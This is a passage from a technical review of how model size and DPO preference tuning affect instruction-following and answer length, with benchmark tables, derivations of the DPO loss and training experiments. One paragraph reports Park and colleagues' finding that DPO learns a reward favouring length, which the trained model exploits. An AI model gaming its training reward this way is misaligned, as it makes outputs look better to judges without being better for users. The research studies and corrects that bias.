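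The same arithmetic widens the gap between model sizes as prompts add constraints. On first-level prompts, which have one constraint, Llama 3.1 passed 65% at 8 billion parameters and 78% at 70 billion. On fourth-level prompts, which have six, the smaller model passed 12% and the larger 37%, about three times as many.

Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models generally follow instructions better, with exceptions. Qwen3 with reasoning off scored 56.2% overall at 8 billion parameters, 60.0% at 14 billion and 58.9% at 32 billion, and GPT-4o mini scored 64.5% against 64.0% for GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues suggest that training a model for broader abilities may have made it somewhat less precise at following instructions. But both drops are smaller than the scores' margin of error, which is nearly 3 points, so neither needs an explanation. The results fit the simpler reading that size stopped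 making a measurable difference somewhere between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The scores for separate kinds of constraint show where the small Llama is weak:

| Model | Format | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 49.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 65.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 72.3 | 69.9 | 83.0 |

The smaller Llama's largest deficit by far is on instructions about which language to use, which is consistent with its trouble with Chinese in LIFEBench. The Qwen3 model is just as small, but it beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama on length and comes within a point or two of it on format. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, so within about a year a different recipe had improved obedience about as much as a ninefold increase in size.

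A small model that follows instructions well in English may do much worse in other languages. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of checkable instructions in 14 Indian languages, larger models generally scored higher, and the gap between English and the other languages was widest for small models and those with less multilingual training. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 85.0% in English and averaged 54.3% in the other languages.

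The most recent large comparison is from October 2026. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents on set topics. Most of the 784 tasks include an outline with separate constraints for its sections. For example, one section of a document about the ice hockey world championships has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole answer. Scores run from 0 to 1 and mainly reflect the share of constraints a model met.

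On tasks with an outline, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.59. More constraints widened the gap. Between the least and most constrained short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 and GPT-5 nano's from 0.71 to 0.47. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document lowered GPT-5 nano's score for a given section by 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5. This pattern is consistent with a shortage of capacity.

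Both models scored 0.71 on tasks without an outline, partly because GPT-5.5 did much worse on these than on the outlined tasks, even though the tasks without an outline had far fewer constraints. The tie was unusual, since GPT-5.4 nano scored only 0.58 on the same tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.57 compared with 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The test automatically checks constraints on language, capital letters, emoji and how often a word appears, but none on the length of an answer. A judge model graded the remaining constraints, which concern content, tables, lists and code, and it agreed only moderately well with human graders. The test is therefore good evidence that small models struggle to keep track of many format and content requirements, but not that they overrun word limits.

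### IFEval scores by size

Developers usually publish IFEval scores when they release a model, so the same test can be used to compare models across a wide range of sizes. Alibaba's Qwen team reports scores for its models from 4 billion parameters upwards alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It also reports scores for its smallest models, and Alibaba Cloud reports them for the largest of the Qwen3.5 family. Where a model has scores both with and without reasoning, the table uses the score with reasoning.

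| Family and year | Parameters | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 0.8 billion | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| | 2 billion | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| | 4 billion | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| | 9 billion | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| | 397 billion | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 1.7 billion | 72.5 | 26.7 |
| | 4 billion (July revision) | 87.4 | 50.4 |
| | 30 billion (July revision) | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 20 billion | 88.2 | 65.1 |
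| | 120 billion | 88.9 | 69.0 |

Three of these models have under 2 billion parameters. One is the Qwen3.5 model labelled 2B, included because *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a comparison of how well base models predict new text, lists its base version at 1.9 billion.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, IFEval scores rise steeply up to 4 billion parameters and then barely change. They increase by 35 points from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters and by 11 from 2 to 4 billion, but by less than 2 from 4 to 9 billion and by less than 2 again from 9 to 397 billion. With 541 prompts, neither of those last two gains is distinguishable from chance. The 27-billion-parameter model, which LLM Stats lists at 95%, reportedly scores higher than the 397-billion one.

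The levelling off may reflect the limits of IFEval, which no longer separates good models. Scores on IFBench, which tests less familiar constraints, keep rising with size, from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 65% at 9 billion and 77% at 397 billion. Neither test scores length limits separately, so a model with a higher score doesn't necessarily break fewer word limits.

The very small models are less predictable. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 scores 52.1% on IFEval at 0.8 billion parameters and 61.2% at 2 billion. The older and slightly smaller Qwen3 1.7B scores 68.2%, but with reasoning on, Qwen3.5 2B scores higher than it does. IronLLM-0.6B, the smallest of the four, beat the other three with reasoning off, though its low IFBench score suggests overfitting. At this size, training data and the way the model is run can matter more than doubling or tripling the parameters.

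Score differences between generations and developers are also large compared with those between sizes. Qwen3.5 at 4 billion parameters scores 8 points higher on IFBench than Qwen3 at 30 billion. Gpt-oss at 20 billion scores slightly higher than Qwen3.5 at 9 billion and 14 points higher than Qwen3 at 30 billion. Someone choosing a model for short or structured answers would learn more from a recent test result than from its parameter count.

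### Differences other than size

Two models in a family usually differ in more than size, which weakens all of these comparisons. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for Nepali written in Latin letters, compares Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B and notes that they also differ in generation, training data and distillation. Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the output of a larger one. A distilled model may have learned its obedience from the larger model, in which case its score is weak evidence of what a model of its size would learn from ordinary data.

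Prompt layout can easily distort a comparison between models. In the same study, with one layout and no fine-tuning, the 8B model returned 141 empty answers and the 3B model returned 4. With a plainer layout, they returned 14 and 9. Empty answers would pass a test of maximum length unless the researchers removed them, but would fail a test of exact length. The larger model's ranking could therefore have depended on the layout and the scoring rule.

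Some pairs of models in the surveys look well matched but differ in more than size. YapBench's two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so changes in training might have cancelled out an effect of size and left their scores nearly identical. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.5 also come from different releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, so names like "mini" and "nano" show which model is smaller but not by how much.

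Even a published size can be ambiguous, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion per token, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 uses 3 billion. That Qwen3 model uses fewer parameters per token than Qwen3.5 4B, which makes its lower IFBench score less surprising. It is not known whether the total count or the per-token count matters more for obedience.

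The surveys are even less informative about preference tuning. Nearly all the chat models in them had been preference-tuned, and their developers describe the recipes only partly or not at all. GPT-4 Turbo may have done poorly in AlpacaEval-LI because raters' preferences taught it to write at length, or because its training included too few examples with word limits. Llama 3's good record could reflect many such examples, cautious preference data or both. Fully open families such as Olmo 3 are more useful for studying the effects of preference tuning.

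## Theory: why preference tuning can lengthen answers

Models usually write longer answers after DPO. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the models' answers to the AlpacaEval requests grew by 8% to 41%. DPO's formula has no term for length, but some researchers attribute the growth to the way the formula adds up an answer's tokens. Others attribute it to training data in which the preferred answers are longer.

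### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training examples, and training tries to reduce it. For one pair of answers, the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt.
- y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one.
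- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model.
- β is the setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A common value is 0.1.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

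Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs.

The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For any reward function r, the model that best meets this goal is:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

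r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute because it depends on every possible answer. DPO avoids computing it by using only differences between rewards. It uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, and the expression inside σ becomes the one in the DPO loss.

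The part of the reward that remains, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length.

### Why the number of tokens matters

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The implicit reward is therefore also a sum:

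implicit reward = β × Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and Σ sums the terms over all the tokens in the answer. Each token adds one term with the same weight, so a longer answer has more terms.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the log ratio averages 0.02 per token over a 300-token answer. Its reward is 0.1 × 300 × 0.02 = 0.60. A 50-token answer with a higher average of 0.05 has a reward of only 0.1 × 50 × 0.05 = 0.25. The long answer has more than twice the reward, although training raised its tokens' probabilities less. Averaging the log ratios instead of adding them reverses the order, giving rewards of 0.002 for the long answer and 0.005 for the short one.

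The sum also makes the reward of a long answer easier to change in training. To raise an answer's reward by 0.35, the average log ratio per token has to rise by 0.07 if the answer has 50 tokens, but by only about 0.012 if it has 300. This does not favour long answers by itself, because lowering a long answer's reward is just as easy. If long answers won as often as they lost, the two effects might roughly cancel.

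*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues, by contrast, that summing log probabilities over an answer's tokens penalises verbosity, because each one is zero or less and a longer answer adds up more of them. That is true of an answer's raw probability, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log probability for the same tokens, and the difference can be positive. The argument applies better to methods that have no reference model.

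### Length bias in raters and judge models

In many preference datasets, long answers win more often than they lose. The first two rows of this table come from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), and the others from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Preference data | Who or what chose | Average length, preferred | Average length, rejected |
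|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (conversations) | People | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | People | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| UltraFeedback (answers from several models) | GPT-4 | 269.1 | 235.4 |
| UltraFeedback prompts (answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct) | A reward model | 357.0 | 365.8 |

The preferred answers are 5% longer in the first dataset, 8% longer in the second and 14% longer in the third. They are slightly shorter in the last dataset, where one model wrote all the answers to a given prompt. The length gap therefore depends on how developers build the pairs, and some developers, including Olmo 3's, adjust it on purpose.

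Averages understate how often raters prefer the longer answer. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 human raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time.

Some of the raters' preference for length is justified, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone cannot show how much of the preference is bias, because raters could cast exactly the same votes whether length really adds value or they all share the same irrational liking for it. A developer who wants to remove the bias has to decide how much of the preference to count as bias, or use evidence other than the votes.

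Judge models have a similar tendency. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 compared the answers of 13-billion-parameter models with those of an older OpenAI model. The correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of different tokens in its answers was 0.96. Better models may also write more, so the correlation does not measure bias alone. Still, the bias is a problem for research on preference tuning. Judge models often choose the preferred answers and then score the trained model, so a method that only lengthened answers could look like an improvement.

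Dubois and colleagues devised the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to correct for this. AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate is the share of requests on which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions, with the difference in length as one input. It then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

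Correcting for length can change which method looks best. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a Llama 3 8B model, a rival method called CPO had a higher ordinary win rate than DPO, 24.6% against 17.7%. With length controlled, DPO led 22.9% to 18.9%.

### Does the formula add to the bias?

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, gives the simplest account of lengthening. If the preferred answers are systematically longer, training that makes them more likely will encourage long answers. But Park and colleagues found far more lengthening than the length difference in the data seemed to explain. They trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on the conversation and summary datasets in the table. After DPO, its answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, though the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

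In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the token sum. They argue that the sum overstates the difference in reward when the preferred answer is longer and understates it when the preferred answer is shorter, so the model learns more from pairs in which the longer answer is preferred.

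The formula only partly supports that conclusion. DPO multiplies the update from each pair by σ(reward of y_l − reward of y_w). With the example's rewards of 0.60 for the long answer and 0.25 for the short one, this weight is 0.41 if raters preferred the long answer and 0.59 if they preferred the short one. The long answer's inflated reward therefore shrinks the update when raters preferred that answer. But that update also raises the probabilities of 300 tokens instead of 50. The formula alone does not show which effect is stronger.

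Lu and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each set. With DPO, the model averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks after the first set and 40.6% after the second, and it scored 6.0% on IFEval after the second. With SamPO, their own method, which uses the same number of tokens from each answer, the averages were 50.8% and 49.7%, and the IFEval score after the second set was 33.9%.

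DPO and SamPO used the same preference pairs, so poor data cannot explain the difference in their results. The experiment is good evidence that the token sum can distort training when the answers in a pair differ in length. But the results are benchmark scores and reward curves, so they do not show how much longer the sum makes a model's answers.

Liu and colleagues take another route to the same suspect. They calculate how sensitive the loss is to the probability of each answer, and find that the ratio of the two sensitivities is:

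sensitivity to π(y_w | x) / sensitivity to π(y_l | x) = π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x)

The loss is therefore more sensitive to the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer would have a probability of about one in a thousand and a 20-token answer about one in a million, so the loss would be about a thousand times more sensitive to the longer answer. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly raises the probability of the long answer when raters preferred it, and mainly lowers it when they rejected it. Making a long rejected answer less likely does not necessarily make the short preferred one more likely, so the two effects would not cancel out.

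The thousandfold imbalance depends on measuring absolute changes in probability, and the same absolute change is proportionally much larger for an unlikely answer. Training changes the parameters through log probabilities, and Rafailov and colleagues' calculation of the update gives the log probabilities of both answers the same weight. The derivation is therefore a weak explanation of why answers get longer.

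The point about rejected answers is stronger. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show that the loss can fall even if training only makes the rejected answer less likely. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers dropped. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers that nobody had compared became more likely. The result doesn't imply that those answers are long.

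Park and colleagues connect that kind of drift to length. They found that implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model had written itself. They conclude that DPO learns a reward that is sound near its training data but favours length outside it, and that the model exploits this flaw.

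The finding is also compatible with a simpler, token-sum explanation. When a tuned model writes an answer, it tends to pick tokens whose probabilities training has raised. The average log ratio per token is then positive, so adding more tokens gives a larger implicit reward. Length would therefore correlate with implicit reward in almost any tuned model.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

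If biased data are the main cause, models trained on pairs of equally long answers should hardly lengthen their answers. If the token sum is the main cause, averaging per token should prevent most of the lengthening, even when the data are biased. If drift is the main cause, answers should grow as the model moves away from the reference, regardless of the answer lengths in the data.

Distance from the reference does not determine length on its own. Park and colleagues found that a smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference, produced longer answers. But when they added a length penalty, models trained with a small β wrote answers no longer than those of models trained with a β of 0.5, even though they had moved further. Much of the lengthening also came early in training. On the conversation data, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass.

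The token sum cannot be the whole cause either. RLHF also lengthens answers, as Park and colleagues point out, but its separate reward model gives each answer a single score rather than a sum over tokens.

In the most informative recent comparison, Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers but did not clearly increase their use of markdown, the symbols that chat models use for headings, lists and bold text. The MultiPref raters favoured markdown about as strongly as length, so both should have increased if DPO simply amplified whatever raters like. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 96 tokens, but the share with markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. On Llama 3.1 8B, it added 68 tokens and hardly changed the use of markdown.

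This suggests that DPO is particularly prone to increasing length, as the token-sum explanation predicts, since a longer answer can add hundreds of terms to the sum while a markdown symbol adds only a few. But in the same study SamPO, which equalises the number of terms, produced longer answers than DPO from the small model and about equally long ones from the larger. If the sum had caused most of the lengthening, SamPO should have produced shorter answers than DPO.

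Other training choices also affect length. Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback data and found no lengthening: the average answer was 421 tokens before and 422 after. Liu and colleagues used the same model and dataset and found an increase from 326 to 393. Lu and colleagues attribute their stable lengths to the model's thorough earlier training, but that cannot explain the different results, since both groups started with the same model.

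A cleaner test would vary the two suspected causes independently. Researchers would prepare three versions of a dataset, with the preferred answers longer than, as long as or shorter than the rejected ones, and train on each version once with the sum and once with the per-token average. They would then compare the lengths of new answers from models at the same distance from the reference model. Lu and colleagues' experiment with two subsets comes closest, but it lacks an equal-length version and measurements of answer length.

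### Remedies as changes to the formula

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, adds a length term inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ( reward of y_w − reward of y_l + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. The extra term acts as a length penalty despite its plus sign, because it attributes part of the raters' choice to length and so leaves less for the model to learn when they preferred the longer answer. In the earlier example, with α at 0.01, the weight on the pair falls from 0.41 to 0.05 if raters preferred the long answer, and rises from 0.59 to 0.95 if they preferred the short one.

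SamPO keeps the same loss but changes how it computes the rewards. If the answers have 300 and 50 tokens, it picks 50 tokens at random from the long one and adds up only their contributions to the reward. The long answer's reward then falls from 0.60 to about 0.10, while the short answer's stays at 0.25.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores those extra tokens. In the example, a weight of 0.5 cuts the long answer's reward to 0.35, and a weight of 0.3 makes the two answers equal at 0.25.

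SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, averages per token. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to win by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Liu and colleagues compared all four methods in 2024. This table gives their AlpacaEval results for two versions of Llama 3 8B, one they trained with SFT themselves and Meta's released Instruct model. LC is the length-controlled win rate.

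| Method | Tokens, own SFT | LC (%) | Tokens, Instruct | LC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 167 | 8.4 | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6 | 393 | 40.2 |
| R-DPO | 155 | 12.2 | 318 | 41.1 |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.6 | 368 | 40.8 |
| SimPO | 194 | 10.0 | 374 | 39.1 |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8 | 308 | 44.0 |

All four methods produced shorter answers than DPO, and two of them, R-DPO and LD-DPO, brought answers below their original length. LD-DPO may lead partly because Liu and colleagues tried a range of weights for it on each model but report a single setting for R-DPO.

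The best weight was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B, all in their chat versions. A lower weight means a stronger correction, so the largest model needed the strongest one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ability, suggesting that more capable models are less sensitive to length. The pattern is only a hint about model size, because the three models come from different families and the weights were chosen by benchmark performance, not by measuring lengthening directly.

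Other results from 2024 show that the corrections can fail or overshoot. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on the conversation data, SamPO cut the average answer from 250 tokens to 113, but SimPO cut it to 15. Where the preferred answer offered to provide some links, the SimPO model replied only "Sure!" On the summary data, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. These models are now old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

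### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO and SamPO against DPO and their own method, BA-DPO. BA-DPO also adds a term for length inside the logistic function, but it learns the strength of the raters' bias during training instead of fixing it in advance. The term applies only when one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other. These are the average answer lengths in tokens:

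| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| BA-DPO (one bias value for all raters) | 341 | 344 |

DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 33% and the larger model's by 22%. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different families and the researchers updated all of the small model's parameters but used LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, on the larger model.

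R-DPO removed 77% of the lengthening in the small model and 89% in the larger one, but only at a setting weaker than the published one. At the published strength, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and used more markdown than DPO's. Even at the weaker setting, Ferrara and colleagues found that R-DPO's implicit reward had begun to favour the shorter answer when lengths differed widely. BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening without this reversal. The rest could reflect useful content in longer answers, smaller length differences that the BA-DPO term ignores, or the token sum.

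Recent results for per-token averaging are mixed. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 56.8%, compared with 52.1% for R-DPO and 49.0% for DPO. But on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, SimPO scored 6.5 out of 10, below DPO's 6.7. Huang and colleagues also added averaging to their own method, which gives some tokens more weight than others. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, but its win rate on a set of harder requests fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. They suspect that averaging steers the model towards a high reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward.

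Developers can average per token and still keep the reference model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes this difference from SimPO in its own variant. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits the basic method, length-normalised DPO, to Ahrabian and colleagues. The reward becomes:

reward = (β/|y|) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

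This version appears in complete training recipes for small models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised objectives that includes it, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with β set to 5 to stop length from counting as quality. The larger β offsets the smaller rewards that averaging produces. In the earlier example, it would give the long answer a reward of 0.10 and the short one 0.25.

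### From longer answers to broken limits

Theory gives good reasons to expect longer default answers when DPO trains on data that favour length, but it does not imply that the model will break a stated limit. Every probability in the loss depends on the prompt x, which includes any instruction such as "at most 50 words". A model can therefore learn to give long answers to open questions and short answers to prompts with a limit, and both changes can lower its loss.

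The effect of preference tuning on obedience depends partly on whether the preference data contain prompts with length limits. If they do, DPO will train the model to obey or overrun those limits, depending on which answers raters choose. If no prompt contains a limit, the loss does not determine whether a habit of writing at length will carry over to prompts that do.

Longer answers and better obedience can also occur together. When Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu 2 13B, its average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while its IFEval score rose from 37% to 43%. That overall score could have risen even if the model became worse at following word limits.

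The remedies have the same gap. R-DPO applies one value of α to every pair, including any whose prompt asks for more than 400 words, so its effect on word caps needs a separate test.

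## Training experiments: what ordinary preference tuning does to obedience

Testing one model before and after preference tuning shows the effect on obedience more directly than comparing finished chat models. Some developers publish scores for each stage of training, and a few researchers have run the comparison themselves. In most of these comparisons, DPO raised the IFEval score or barely changed it. Where the score fell, the preference data are a more likely cause than DPO itself.

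IFEval mixes many kinds of constraint, however, and only one of these studies counted broken word limits. In that study, training on ordinary preference pairs, not designed to teach length limits, didn't teach base models to respect a limit or make obedient chat models disobedient.

### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each training stage for two kinds of Olmo 3 model. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. All figures are percentages.

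| Model | IFEval after SFT | IFEval after DPO | IFBench after SFT | IFBench after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

DPO changed the Instruct models' IFEval scores by less than half a point, so the models met the benchmark's constraints about as often as before. On AlpacaEval, the judge model preferred their answers far more often after DPO. The smaller model's length-controlled win rate rose from 21.8% to 43.3%, and the larger model's from 42.2% to 69.7%.

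The larger Instruct model also gained 6.6 points on IFBench. The team used IFEval during development but treated IFBench as an unseen test, so this gain is unlikely to come from picking the version that scored best. Chance may explain part of the gain, because a score near 30% on 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Both Think models did worse on both tests after DPO, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, though no single drop is larger than the margin of error. Ettinger and colleagues write that precise instruction-following improves across the stages of training. For the Think models, that is true only because RLVR later more than made up for the loss.

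An experiment on an earlier 7-billion-parameter Think model helps explain the drop. The team had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write every rejected answer. They call this delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the two. DPO on these pairs lowered the IFEval score from 79.7% to 75.2%. When the team instead applied SFT to the preferred answers alone, the score fell to 76.0%. SFT lowered the score almost as much as DPO did, so the preferred answers probably caused the drop, rather than DPO's formula. On other tests, DPO improved mathematics and coding, whereas SFT lowered every score.

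Delta learning also teaches a model little about constraints. Qwen3 32B, which writes the preferred answers, scores 87.4% on IFEval, and Qwen3 0.6B, which writes the rejected ones, scores 62.3%. If their failures were independent, only the preferred answer would comply in about 33% of pairs on prompts like IFEval's, and only the rejected answer in 8%. Both would comply in 54%, and those pairs contain no information about the constraint.

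### How much the preference data matter

For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues took one 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and applied DPO with six different sets of preference pairs.

| Preference data | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the older OLMo 2 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New pairs chosen by a judge model | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| New pairs, always including weak models' answers | 81.9 | 44.4 |
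| As above, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Delta learning | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The new judged pairs were meant to improve on the earlier ones by using a better judge model and answers from more recent models. The results were disappointing, and the team suspected this was because all the answers were now good, so the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. Deliberately adding weak answers raised the average score across the team's tests. It also raised the IFEval score slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

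IFEval scores differed by 5.9 points between training on the OLMo 2 pairs and training on the delta-learning pairs. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain this gap. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) repeated DPO with four random seeds, and the IFEval scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The same study compared DPO with five other established methods, including SimPO. All six methods scored between 53.5% and 54.9%, compared with 52.3% after SFT. These results come from a different model, but they suggest that the choice of data can matter more for obedience than the method.

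A judge model's ratings are a poor guide to choosing training data for obedience. Delta learning nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but produced the worst IFEval result, while the OLMo 2 pairs produced the best IFEval score and the smallest gain on AlpacaEval.

About 42,000 of the 260,000 prompts in the final Olmo 3 preference data, or 16%, came from collections of precise instructions, compared with 6% of the SFT data. IFEval scores still barely moved, probably because the team chose preferred answers by the size of the model that wrote them or by a judge model's score. Neither method guarantees that the preferred answer met the prompt's constraint or that the rejected one broke it.

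### Tülu 3's constraint pairs

DPO made a much larger difference to Tülu 3, whose preference data included pairs designed to teach the model to follow constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval after SFT and 81.1% after DPO.

Two of the preference sets in *Tulu 3* consist of prompts with stated constraints. IF-augmented adds the kinds of constraints used in IFEval to ordinary requests. Persona IF uses requests written from the viewpoint of invented people. In each Persona IF pair, the preferred answer responds to the full request, and the rejected answer responds to a version with one constraint relaxed. If the original request asks for three paragraphs and no commas, for example, the rejected answer might have three paragraphs with commas. Training on such pairs teaches the model to prefer answers that keep the constraint.

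The gain appears in more than one base model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used the public Tülu 3 preference pairs to tune two models that had been through the same SFT. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.5% to 80.4% on IFEval, and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 68.1% to 78.0%.

The same paper tried to build a better mixture from Tülu 3's pairs and four other public sets, keeping pairs with well-written prompts and preferred answers that a reward model also scored higher. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, scored about a point lower on IFEval than the Tülu 3 pairs did. The paper suggests that the filter removed useful instruction-following examples. After adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 others, both models scored one or two points higher than with the Tülu 3 pairs. These small differences could be chance, and the 3,000 extra pairs also contained requests for information and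 reasoning questions, which need not constrain the form of the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can drop about 30% of the pairs without a clear loss of obedience than that the added pairs improve it.

Tülu 3's data combined ordinary pairs with constraint pairs, so its 8-point gain can't be credited to ordinary preference tuning alone. The gain also didn't extend equally to every kind of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model still met only 69% of IFEval's length constraints after DPO.

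### Limiting length differences in Olmo 3's data

Ettinger and colleagues also changed their preference data to shorten the Instruct models' answers. They had found that in a fifth of the pairs chosen by a judge model, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, longer than the rejected one. For delta-learning pairs the figure was higher, at 564 tokens, because large models tend to write more than small ones.

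To reduce this bias, the team kept only chat and multi-turn pairs in which the two lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. They chose this limit by training models on datasets built with different limits and comparing the models' scores, answer lengths and behaviour in informal trials.

DPO on the filtered data produced substantially shorter answers. Theories of lengthening differ in how much of it they attribute to the data and how much to DPO's sum over tokens. The team changed the pairs but kept the formula, so this result shows that the data matter, but not that biased data are the only cause.

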